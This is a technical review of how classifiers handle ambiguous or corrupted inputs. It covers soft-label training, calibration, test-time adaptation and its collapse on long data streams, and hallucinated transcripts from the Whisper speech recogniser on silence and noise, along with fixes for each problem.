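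The FER+ figure of 33.5% is more reliable, because the groups are almost the same size. Ten people labelling perfectly clear faces would each have to make mistakes about 12% of the time to disagree on 72% of them, which is a high error rate for workers whom Barsoum and colleagues screened with test questions. Still, the figure counts a nine-to-one vote and an even split equally as disagreement.

The correlations use the amount of disagreement, so they do not depend on unanimity. Slips still add noise, especially on CIFAR-10H, where the ranking of many images depends on whether nobody, one person or two people dissented. The link between model uncertainty and real ambiguity is therefore probably stronger than the measured 0.24 to 0.35. This noise may also partly explain why the correlations are higher on FER+. Singh and Pakrashi link the difference to the majority votes used to train the FER+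 networks, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to tell whether that is the cause.

Disagreement among networks was a better warning of errors than disagreement among people. When people disagreed about a face, the networks' majority answer differed from the human majority 9% of the time if the networks were unanimous and 36% of the time if they weren't. On CIFAR-10H, people disagreed but the networks agreed on 5,044 images, and the networks' answer was wrong on only 8 of them. A developer who only wants the right label would gain little by sending those images to a person.

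### Training on the whole distribution

Singh and Pakrashi argue that confident answers to ambiguous images are the expected result of training on single labels, which contain no information about ambiguity. The alternative is to train on the human label distribution, often called soft labels. Training then minimises

L = −Σ p(i) log q(i),

where p(i) is the share of people who chose label i and q(i) is the network's probability for it. With a single label, p is 1 for that label and 0 for the rest. The table shows the penalty L on the 60/40 face for a confident network and for one that reproduces the split.

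| Network's probabilities (sadness / neutral) | Single label "sadness" | Human label distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 99% / 1% | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Single labels reward the confident network, while the human distribution rewards the one that reproduces the votes.

Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on CIFAR-10H, once with single labels and once with human distributions. Training on the human distributions raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images. On a harder set of shrunken ImageNet photographs showing less typical examples, such as zebras for "horse", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The probabilities improved more than the accuracy. On the harder set, the penalty L, measured against the true labels, fell from 2.9 to 1.8. The networks became far less confident when wrong, but only slightly less confident when right.

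These networks were each trained on only 9,000 images, so Peterson and colleagues also tried networks already trained on the 50,000 ordinary training images. The researchers compared soft labels for each image with a simpler scheme that gives all images in a category the same distribution, so every cat image is labelled with the average of the votes across cat images. The table shows the results for one network, VGG. Lower numbers are better.

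| Final training | Mismatch with human votes | Penalty on newly collected images |
|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Average distribution for the category | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Distribution for each image | 0.34 | 0.48 |

Separate votes for each image clearly helped the network match people. When the networks were scored against ordinary labels on the new images, the category averages did nearly as well, and slightly better for another network, PyramidNet. A developer who only wants more sensible probabilities may therefore need to know which categories people confuse, but not how they voted on every image. The votes are still needed to find the ambiguous images, and they aren't very expensive to collect for small images, since the workers' pay for all of CIFAR-10H came to about $3,900.

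Accuracy rose by a similar amount on FER+. Barsoum and colleagues trained a network five times with each of several methods. Its accuracy averaged 83.9% with majority labels, 84.7% with the full distribution of votes, and 85.0% when each pass through the data used a label drawn at random from each image's votes. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority emotion, so these figures don't measure how closely the network's probabilities matched the split among people.

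### When should a model decline to answer?

A system can pass difficult images to a person instead of answering. The standard rule for this, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, weighs the cost of an error against the cost of declining. Let an error cost 1 and declining cost d. If the most likely label has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should decline whenever

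p < 1 − d.

If a person's time costs a fifth as much as an error, d is 0.2 and the threshold is 80%. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) credit Charles Elkan with the more general result that the probabilities and the costs of errors determine the best decision thresholds.

The rule works only if p is right. Suppose a system is shown 100 faces like the 60/40 one, and every answer that a viewer would dispute counts as an error. Declining all of them gives a total penalty of 20, and answering "sadness" each time gives about 40. A network with 60% confidence would correctly decline, but one with 97% confidence would answer every time, because its expected penalty under the rule would be only 3.

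Raising the confidence threshold doesn't help if confidence is unrelated to ambiguity, because the system then rejects clear and ambiguous images alike. It helps a little if the two are moderately correlated. When Singh and Pakrashi kept only images with an average confidence above 95%, human entropy on FER+ fell from 0.247 to 0.156, or from about two dissenters in ten to one in ten. However, the system would have rejected half of the faces. On CIFAR-10H, entropy fell from 0.075 to 0.057, and the system would have rejected 16% of the images.

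Kang and Mussmann describe how Maithra Raghu and colleagues trained models to predict directly which medical cases experts would disagree on, so that those cases could get a second opinion. This worked better than deriving the uncertainty from a classifier's confidence. Like training on soft labels, this approach requires several opinions on each training case.

Whether ambiguous images should go to a person at all is open to dispute. Kang and Mussmann argue that errors on them matter less, since either answer is defensible when the votes are close. For yes-or-no questions, they set the cost of an error at

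| log( (yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1) ) |.

An error carries a penalty of 2.40 if people voted ten to nothing on the label and 0.34, about a seventh as much, if they voted six to four. This scoring method was tested on barn-camera pictures in which several people had looked for injuries on turkeys. A fine-tuned ResNet-50 got 4.8% of the pictures wrong, but these accounted for only 2.3% of the total possible penalty, so its errors were concentrated on pictures that also divided people. The method is sensible for scoring a filter for online comments, for example. In medicine it could be misleading, because a close vote shows only that a case is hard to judge, and an error on it could still do harm.

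### Confidence on corrupted images

For years, tests found that networks' confidence became less reliable on corrupted images. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration both got worse as corruption became more severe. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, worked well under mild corruption but not under severe corruption. On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, the gap between confidence and accuracy was at least 29 percentage points for an ordinary network and at least 18 after scaling. Averaging the outputs of five networks gave most of the benefit of averaging a larger group.

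Newer networks can behave in the opposite way. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older networks with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, on clean and corrupted ImageNet images. On clean images, the newer networks were less confident than they were accurate. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, but its calibration error was 9.4 points, compared with 3.8 for an older, less accurate vision transformer. As corruption became more severe, calibration error grew for the older networks and shrank for the newer ones.

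This improvement is partly a coincidence, because two errors offset each other. Suppose a network is right on 86% of clean images with an average confidence of 77%, which makes it underconfident by 9 points. If blur lowers its accuracy to 65% and its confidence to 62%, its confidence has fallen by less than its accuracy, which offsets most of the initial underconfidence and shrinks the gap to 3 points.

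Correcting that underconfidence on clean images can therefore worsen calibration on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error on clean images from 9.4 points to 1.6. But for EVA, it increased the error by 1.8 points at corruption severity 4 and by 3.4 points at severity 5. An operator who expects heavy corruption should check the correction on corrupted images before using it.

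Calibration error again rose along with classification error, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT, when Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions and applied 15 corruptions. They conclude that the good results on ImageNet came from training on huge numbers of similar pictures, not from the design of the networks. Hospitals rarely have that many images of their own.

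Some corrections work better than ordinary temperature scaling when inputs change. For single networks, Roschewitz and colleagues got the best calibration under realistic shifts by adding a few unrelated pictures, such as close-ups of textures, to the images used for the correction. For groups of networks, leaving those pictures out and correcting each network before averaging worked better. *TrustMix* (2026) introduces a method that needs only clean images for the correction. In the paper's own tests on CIFAR and ImageNet pictures at the highest severity, the method had the lowest calibration error or tied for the lowest.

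None of these corrections is designed to detect human disagreement. Temperature scaling never changes which label the network ranks first, and fitting it to one label per image adds no information about how different people would label that image. A network can be well calibrated against CIFAR-10's recorded labels and still give no sign that many people would mistake a particular cat for a dog.

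## Models that adapt while the corruption keeps changing

Developers usually fit a correction such as temperature scaling once, before a network goes into use, and then leave the network's weights fixed. Test-time adaptation instead keeps updating the network during use, from the unlabelled images it receives. For example, a camera that spends an hour in fog supplies thousands of foggy images that the network can adjust to.

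The safest way to adapt a network is to recompute only the averages inside it. Methods that also train the network on its own answers can improve accuracy more at first, but many of them ruin it over a long stream of changing images.

### Recomputing averages and variances

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values that pass between other layers. For each pattern detector, such a layer computes

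y = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β,

where x is the detector's response, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its responses, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. Ordinarily μ and σ come from the training images and stay fixed.

Corruption changes the responses, so the stored mean and standard deviation no longer fit. Suppose a detector's responses to clean photographs have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. A strong response of 14 becomes (14 − 10) / 4 = 1, before the scale and shift. If low contrast shrinks every response to a fifth, the same pattern gives 2.8, which becomes (2.8 − 10) / 4 = −1.8, the value of an unusually weak response. Using the low-contrast pictures' own mean of 2 and standard deviation of 0.8 gives (2.8 − 2) / 0.8 = 1, the same value as for the clean photographs.

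Recomputing μ and σ from each incoming batch requires no labels and changes no weights. *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time* (Marsden, Döbler and Yang, 2022) credits Steffen Schneider and colleagues with showing in 2020 that this significantly improves accuracy on corrupted images. The table gives error rates from the 2022 paper's own tests, all at severity 5. CIFAR100-C applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to small pictures in 100 categories.

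| Test images | μ and σ from training | μ and σ from each test batch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 43.5% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR100-C | 46.4% | 35.4% |
| ImageNet-C | 82.0% | 68.6% |

The effect varies by corruption. On ImageNet-C, the error on pixelated images fell from 79.3% to 51.3%, but under defocus blur it rose from 81.7% to 84.7%. New averages can restore the typical size of a response, but not the detail that blur has removed.

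The averages also depend on what the batch shows. Marsden and colleagues simulated a drive from a city onto a highway, in which the objects in view changed along with the weather. A network that labels every pixel scored 28.7 out of 100 with the stored averages, 32.8 with averages from the current images, and 37.2 with a mixture of 90% stored and 10% current values.

### TENT: training for confidence

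TENT, short for test entropy minimisation, recomputes μ and σ in the same way but also adjusts γ and β. It leaves all other weights alone. With no labels to learn from, it trains the network to be more confident, by reducing the average entropy of its predictions over a batch of B images:

L = −(1/B) Σ_i Σ_c p(c | x_i) log p(c | x_i).

This is the same entropy used earlier to measure disagreement among people, but not divided by log K. In the first example, scores of 2 for fox, 1 for dog and 0 for deer gave probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, with an entropy of 0.83. Doubling the scores changes the probabilities to 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% and lowers the entropy to 0.44.

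Training for confidence can work because a network's confident predictions tend to be right more often than its less confident ones. If most of its predictions are right, settings that make it more confident are likely to suit the new images better.

But the formula contains no true labels. If a batch has equal numbers of foxes, dogs and deer, a network that answers "fox" to every picture with full confidence is right only a third of the time. It still has L = 0, the same as a network that identifies every animal correctly with full confidence.

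A classifier with two answers shows how training can drift toward that second solution. Let s be the score for "fox" minus the score for "dog", and p the probability of "fox". Differentiating the entropy shows that each training step pushes s in proportion to

s · p · (1 − p).

| Probability of "fox" | Push toward "fox" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.22 |
| 99% | 0.05 |
| 99.9% | 0.007 |

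If the network classifies a dog as a fox with 60% confidence, adaptation pushes the prediction toward "fox" as strongly as it would for a real fox, and the push grows as confidence rises to 80%. Since every image passes through the same γ and β, changes that favour "fox" for one image can favour it for others, and the next batch may contain more animals misclassified as foxes, which adaptation then reinforces. The push almost vanishes near full confidence, so a network that reaches this state tends to stay there.

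*Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (Ma, Li and Xiang, 2025) reports this bias in a vision transformer. After adapting to noisy ImageNet photographs, with equal numbers in every category, the model still heavily favoured some categories in its answers. An operator cannot detect this failure from the model's confidence, because the training keeps raising confidence whether or not the answers are right.

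Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, reproduced the failure in a model with one batch-normalisation layer and a linear classifier. They used two clouds of points in a plane, one for each class, then rotated the clouds slightly and added noise, mostly at right angles to the line between the clouds. With a noise variance of 4 in that direction, accuracy rose and stayed high. With a variance of 25, it rose at first and then collapsed, because the model could become still more confident by relying on the noise. An early improvement therefore does not prove that adaptation will stay safe.

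### Fifteen corruptions in a row

In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) ran TENT through all fifteen corruptions of CIFAR100-C at severity 5, with 10,000 images per corruption and no resets in between. The table gives error rates for five of the corruptions.

| Position and corruption | No adaptation | New averages only | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gaussian noise | 73.0% | 42.1% | 37.2% |
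| 5. Glass blur | 54.1% | 41.9% | 51.2% |
| 8. Snow | 39.5% | 34.9% | 58.4% |
| 11. Brightness | 29.5% | 26.5% | 70.4% |
| 15. JPEG compression | 41.2% | 41.2% | 90.4% |
| Average of all fifteen | 46.4% | 35.4% | 60.9% |

TENT was the best of the three on the first corruption but worse than no adaptation from the sixth onward. Brightness changes are among the easiest corruptions for the unadapted network, yet TENT got 70% of those images wrong, so its earlier updates must have caused the damage rather than the difficulty of the images.

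TENT lost accuracy on real photographs too, though more slowly. Wang and colleagues tested a network on street scenes in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, and repeated the sequence ten times. They measured how much the regions it marked overlapped with the true ones. With TENT, the score in fog fell from 69.0 in the first round to 61.8 in the last, and the score at night fell from 40.2 to 29.8. The unadapted network scored 69.1 in fog and 40.3 at night in every round.

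CoTTA trains the network to match the averaged predictions of a copy that changes more slowly, and resets a small random share of the weights to their original values at each step. Its error averaged 32.5% on CIFAR100-C, and its performance did not decline over the ten rounds of street scenes.

### Continually Changing Corruptions

Press and colleagues suspected that such tests were too short to show whether a method is stable. The usual long test on ImageNet pictures ran through the fifteen corruptions of ImageNet-C one after another, using 750,000 images in all. It switched abruptly between corruptions, some much harder than others, which made a slow decline in accuracy difficult to see.

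Their benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two corruptions to every image. To turn zoom blur into snow, for example, it lowers the severity of the blur and raises that of the snow in steps of 0.25. It orders these steps so that an unadapted ResNet-50 keeps roughly the same accuracy throughout. The researchers first measured how hard each combination is by running that network on 463 million corrupted images.

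CCC has three difficulty levels, at which the unadapted network gets about 34%, 17% and 2% of images right. Each level has nine runs, which combine three speeds of change with three orderings of the corruptions, and each run contains 7.5 million images. At medium difficulty and medium speed, the change from one corruption to the next typically takes about 68,000 images.

The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over each whole stream. The second column is the older test with the corruptions joined end to end.

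| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New averages only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| TENT | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA minimises entropy like TENT, but skips images the network is very unsure about and images whose predictions resemble earlier ones. Press and colleagues call a model collapsed once its accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation. ETA did very well on the older test but collapsed on CCC-Medium. Six of the seven published methods that update weights collapsed on at least two of the three levels.

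The exception was EATA, which is ETA with a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values. It was less reliable with other networks. On CCC-Medium, a vision transformer scored 38.5% with EATA and 42.0% without adaptation, and a stronger penalty lowered the score further. Recomputing the averages alone also scored higher than the unadapted ResNet-50 at every level, so on a long stream the simplest method was safer than most of the more complex ones.

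### Resetting every 1,000 batches

RDumb, in the last row of the table, adapts the network with ETA's method but restores all the original weights every 1,000 batches (64,000 images). Press and colleagues chose this interval using ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions, where accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 batches, 46.7% every 1,000 and 46.4% every 2,000.

Resetting works because ETA learns quickly and its accuracy then declines slowly. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, so a network that is reset stays near its best accuracy for most of the time between resets.

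RDumb beat every other method in the table, but it wasn't always the best choice with other networks. On CCC-Hard, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix scored 17.7% with EATA and 14.7% with RDumb. A Swin transformer, another patch-based network, scored 9.3% without adaptation and 8.0% with RDumb, so adaptation can hurt performance even with frequent resets.

### Choosing when and where to reset

Resetting a network on a fixed schedule can interrupt it when it is doing well. Lim, Hwang and Lee measured accuracy just before and after each of RDumb's resets in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (March 2026). About 40% of the resets reduced accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, and the network then needed an average of 214 batches to recover. The helpful resets raised accuracy by only 4.3 points on average.

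Their alternative resets the network when its answers become concentrated on a few labels. The program averages the scores over a batch, turns them into probabilities p̂ with the softmax, and computes

C = Σ p̂(k) log p̂(k).

With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, C is −6.9 if all labels are equally likely and 0 if one label has all the probability. The program resets when C rises above its running average. A camera that mostly sees foxes therefore will not cause constant resets, because the average of C is already high.

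The program also chooses how much of the network to reset. It restores a share of the layers

r = r₀ + λ(C − C̄),

where C̄ is the running average and r₀ and λ are constants, starting from the output end. In a network with 15 layers, r = 0.5 would restore the last eight. Lim and colleagues start there because earlier research on wrongly labelled training data found that the damage begins in the last layers. An additional penalty pulls important weights back toward values that worked earlier in the stream.

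They added both kinds of reset to ROID, a 2024 method that keeps blending the adapted weights with the original ones. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with RDumb's resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with adaptive, partial resets | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

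ROID stayed well above the unadapted network without any resets, so the finding that nearly all methods collapse applies to those available in 2023. But EATA scored 0.8% on CCC-Hard in these tests, below the unadapted network. Press and colleagues had measured 8.7% with their own version, so the performance of even the one method that had seemed stable depends on the implementation.

Adaptive resets helped most on the hardest images, where they scored 6.8 points higher than RDumb's resets. Choosing when to reset and resetting only some layers both seem to matter. In a smaller test on CCC-Hard, resetting all layers each time lowered accuracy from 21.4% to 16.0%, and resetting on a fixed schedule lowered it to 17.2%. But the fixed schedule had only one reset every 20,000 batches, so that comparison may exaggerate the value of good timing.

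When Lim and colleagues randomly varied how long each corruption lasted, RDumb's fixed-interval resets lowered ROID's accuracy on CCC-Hard from 16.5% to 16.0%, while adaptive resets raised it to 21.6%. The adaptive version took 0.200 seconds per batch instead of 0.125. When added to EATA, a 2025 method called ReservoirTTA was about a percentage point more accurate than adaptive resets on the two easier CCC levels, but much less accurate on CCC-Hard.

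### Why a 2026 study saw no collapse

In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (August 2026) ran TENT through 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C without a reset and found no sustained decline in accuracy. The stream cycled through six corruptions at severity 5, with 32 batches of each, so Gaussian noise and motion blur appeared twice. Between the first and second appearances, TENT's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.4% under Gaussian noise and from 86.5% to 86.7% under motion blur.

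Part of that gain may come from repeated images. The method that recomputes the averages carries nothing over from one batch to the next, and it scored exactly 72.46% on both blocks of noise and 85.94% on both blocks of blur. The second block of each type therefore probably contained the same images as the first.

The stream was also very short. A CCC run has about 117,000 batches of 64 images, more than 450 times as many as this stream. Even the CIFAR100-C run of Wang and colleagues had 750 batches, if they used batches of 200 images, the size Marsden and colleagues adopted from them. That run had just finished glass blur after 250 batches. TENT's average error up to then was 40.8%, compared with 52.8% for the unadapted network, so TENT would have looked successful if the run had stopped there.

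Results on ImageNet-C are more direct evidence that length matters. Wang and colleagues found that TENT raised accuracy from 17.6% to 33.5% with 5,000 images per corruption, while Press and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 18.0% to 15.6% with 50,000. Both teams used the same corruptions at the same severity, though their training settings may have differed.

However, TENT did not collapse when Press and colleagues ran it on 100 million CIFAR-10-C images at severity 5, so length alone does not cause collapse. This task is easier, so TENT has fewer mistakes to reinforce. With recomputed averages, a network gets about 80% of these images right, compared with 65% on CIFAR100-C, 31% on ImageNet-C and 7% on CCC-Hard. This fits the model with two clouds of points, in which stronger noise turned a stable run into a collapse. But the number of possible labels rises from 10 to 1,000 across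 these tests, and the networks differ too, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

TENT can also do worse than no adaptation on CIFAR-10-C. When Wang and colleagues gradually raised and lowered the severity of each corruption, TENT averaged 30.7% error, against 24.8% without adaptation. Marsden and colleagues measured 20.4% error for TENT in a similar test. Wang and colleagues averaged over ten different sequences of the corruptions, and the order may be one reason for the difference.

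The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, can't explain why adaptation went so much worse on CIFAR100-C than in the August study, because both used the same training algorithm with the same rate, 0.001. It probably affects how soon a collapse comes, because larger updates move the weights further in the same number of batches. Ma and colleagues found that their modified form of entropy minimisation tolerated a range of learning rates ten times as wide as TENT's. None of these studies varied the learning rate and the length of the stream together, so it is unclear whether a smaller rate would prevent a collapse or only delay it.

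Adaptation can also slightly reduce accuracy without causing a collapse. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested TENT separately on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, starting from a fresh network each time. TENT raised average accuracy by 13.3 points, and by 24.9 points at severity 5, but lowered accuracy in six cases. These were mild changes of brightness, fog, contrast and focus, on which the unadapted network was already right at least 90% of the time. The losses were small, such as 1.1 points for the mildest change of brightness. Recomputing the network's averages, which changes no weights, produced a mean gain of 12.2 points on its own, so most of TENT's benefit came from that step.

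## Speech recognition on silence and background noise

Unlike a classifier, which has to choose a label even for a photograph that fits none of them, a speech recogniser can write nothing when nobody is speaking. Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, often writes a fluent sentence instead, which researchers call a hallucination. The fault affects many users. Fortune (2024) reported that Oracle and Microsoft offered Whisper on their cloud platforms, and people still download one version about 4.6 million times a month, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026).

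### How Whisper chooses each word

Whisper has two parts. An encoder turns up to 30 seconds of sound into lists of numbers, and a decoder uses them to write the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the decoder computes a probability for every possible next token from the audio a and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole transcript is the product

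P(w₁, …, wₙ | a) = P(w₁ | a) × P(w₂ | a, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | a, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

Radford, Kim and colleagues call this decoder an "audio-conditional language model" in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). Like any language model, it has learned which words tend to follow which.

When someone says "thank you", the audio makes "thank" far more likely than any other first word. Silence gives little reason to prefer one word to another, so the probabilities depend mostly on what was common in the training transcripts. If "thank" gets 20%, the end-of-transcript marker gets 15%, and thousands of other tokens share the rest, a decoder that always takes the most likely token writes "thank". After that, "you" is very likely whatever the audio contains, and so is "for watching" after "thank you".

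The training data probably encouraged this. Radford and colleagues used 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet and found that many of the transcripts were incomplete or misaligned with the audio. They included only a sample of the segments without speech, for which the right output is a special no-speech marker. Early versions of Whisper also guessed speakers' names because many transcripts contained names. The researchers stopped this by training the models further on transcripts without them.

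### Invented sentences in recorded interviews

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper adds text when transcribing real speech. They used nearly 40 hours of English interviews from AphasiaBank, an archive of recordings. Some of the 437 participants had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were a control group. They talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023.

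Invented text usually differed between the two runs, so the researchers looked for segments whose transcripts differed and were longer than what the person had said. They then checked these segments by hand. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's first transcript began "Take the bread and add butter" and continued "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." The second continued with a different cooking instruction.

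The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invention that was identical in both runs. They judged 38% of the 312 transcripts with invented text harmful. Of the 312, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% contained the language of broadcasters or links to websites. One transcript added a "terror knife" and several killings to a story about a boy and an umbrella.

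Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Pauses may explain part of the gap, since 41% of the average recording from people with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. In the researchers' statistical model, that difference in silence multiplies the odds of invented text by about 1.3, all else being equal. But within each group, segments with invented text had only slightly more silence than the rest (42.4% against 40.6% for people with aphasia), so pauses are a poor predictor of which segments will contain invented text.

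These figures are from spring 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues sent the 187 segments to Whisper again that December, only 12 still produced invented text. Chance can't explain the drop, because about five in six of the earlier transcripts of those segments had contained invented text. The researchers attribute it to a November update to Whisper. They found no comparable inventions when they ran the same segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. But they had selected the segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison couldn't show whether the other services fail on different segments.

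### Why the standard score can miss the fault

Developers usually judge speech recognisers by word error rate (WER),

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words and N the number of words actually spoken. For the bread and peanut butter, Whisper got two of six words wrong and added nine, so the WER is 11/6, or 183%. Without the invented sentence it would be 33%.

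If nobody speaks, N is zero and the WER is undefined. A test that reports only WER therefore has to leave out silent recordings, where Whisper fails most often. Even on recordings of speech, rare inventions barely change the average WER. The segments in Koenecke and colleagues' study averaged about 14 words, so ten invented words in each of 1.4% of the segments would raise the overall WER by only about one percentage point.

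Researchers who test recognisers on silence report the share of clips for which the recogniser outputs any text. This share depends on whether punctuation counts as text, so *AURA* (2026) reports it both ways. Zolkepli ran large-v3, a widely used version of Whisper, on 42 recordings of faint room noise. It produced output for all of them, but words for only 61.9%. The other outputs were punctuation, such as a single full stop.

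### Thresholds for silence and low probability

OpenAI's software includes several rules for catching these failures. Their thresholds are fixed numbers chosen by the developers, not learned from data.

| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| No-speech marker above 60% and average log probability below −1 | Treat the segment as silent |
| Average log probability below −1 | Try again with more randomness |
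| Text compresses by a factor of more than 2.4 | Try again with more randomness |

An average log probability of −1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% per token. Repetitive text compresses well, so the compression rule is meant to catch loops in which Whisper keeps repeating a phrase.

Fluent invented text can pass all three rules. Suppose the four words of "thank you for watching" have probabilities of 30%, 90%, 80% and 95%. Their average log probability is −0.40, well above the threshold, so the software keeps the phrase even if the no-speech marker has a probability of 90%. Radford and colleagues combined the marker with the log-probability threshold because the marker alone did not identify silence reliably. As with ambiguous images, a network can be highly confident in an answer that the input does not support.

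The silence rule lowered the average word error rate on seven sets of long recordings from 10.6% to 10.2%. Radford and colleagues describe the rules as a workaround. These hand-written rules are part of the surrounding software, not the model, so they are easily lost when the model runs in a different program. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program that companies use to run models, has no settings for any of these thresholds.

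### A list of phrases to delete

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of animal noises, machines, static, silence and other sounds, after removing files whose tags suggested speech or music. The model produced words for 40.3% of the files. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%. Others included "so" and "subtitles by the amara org community". The last is a credit from a subtitling site, which suggests that video subtitles in the training data are one source of the phrases.

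The sound in a file had little influence on the words Whisper produced. When the researchers cut or extended 200 of the files to a new length, at most 31% of the outputs matched the text for the original file. Whisper produced text for 52% of one-second clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of thirty-second clips.

Because the same invented phrases kept recurring, Barański and colleagues built a list of them to delete from transcripts. To avoid deleting real speech, they included a phrase only if it had appeared more than four times and a separate language model rated it as unusual in English. That rule excludes "thank you", the most common invention, along with "so", "okay" and "i m sorry". The common phrases they name that fail the rule make up about 39% of all inventions, and texts that appeared only once make up another 33%. The list can therefore exactly match at most about 28% of inventions,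 although it can also remove a listed phrase from a longer text.

The researchers measured the effect by adding sounds lasting up to 30 seconds before or after short speech recordings. The table gives the word error rate (WER) when the sounds did not overlap the speech.

| Treatment | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 104.8% |
| Whisper's setting for skipping silences longer than 20 seconds | 39.8% |
| Removing loops and listed phrases | 17.1% |
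| Removing audio without speech first (Silero voice detector) | 8.0% |
| Voice detector, then removing loops and listed phrases | 6.5% |

The list is a useful addition to a voice detector but a weaker remedy by itself. Barański and colleagues also report that no detected hallucinations remained after they used it, but this was guaranteed because they counted a hallucination as detected only if it was a loop or on the list.

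Deleting phrases also removes them when someone actually says them. If a presenter ends a video with "thanks for watching", the transcript would lose that sentence, but a doctor dictating notes is unlikely to need "subtitles by". Barański and colleagues suggest checking whether the sounds of a suspect phrase fit the audio before deleting it, though this takes more computation. Zolkepli tested a much larger list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. It matched 53.6% of large-v3's outputs on clips without speech, but also roughly a fifth of outputs on clips with speech. He concludes that such a list works only when the operator already knows that the clip contains no speech.

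### Retraining three attention heads

Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, tried to fix the fault in the model itself. Each layer of large-v3's decoder has 20 attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. The researchers switched off one head number at a time and ran the model on 8,732 short clips of city sounds, such as air conditioners and street music.

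In Wang and colleagues' test, the unmodified model produced text for 99.97% of the clips, far more than the 40.3% that Barański and colleagues found. Punctuation explains little of the difference, because the output for 55.2% of the clips was the word "so". The main reason may be that Barański and colleagues kept the default settings of OpenAI's software, including its silence rules, while Wang and colleagues deliberately used no such processing.

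| Version of large-v3 | Clips with text | WER on clear audiobook speech |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 99.97% | 2.12% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% |
| Whole decoder retrained on noise | 0.01% | 100% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 retrained on noise | 15.51% | 2.19% |

The retraining used 105 hours of sounds without speech, each paired with an empty transcript. Retraining the whole decoder this way made it useless, with a word error rate (WER) of 100%, the same as a model that outputs no text. Retraining only the three heads removed most of the invented text and barely affected the transcription of clear speech.

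The researchers retrained heads 1, 6 and 11 in each of the decoder's 32 layers, or 96 of its 640 self-attention heads, so "three heads" understates how much of the model they changed. Heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection. The experiment therefore shows that retraining a limited part of the decoder is enough to suppress the fault, but not that three particular units cause it.

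In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) used the encoder's internal values to predict when Whisper would invent text. By adjusting those values while the model ran, they reduced the share of clips without speech for which large-v3 produced text from 86.9% to 27.3%, without retraining the model.

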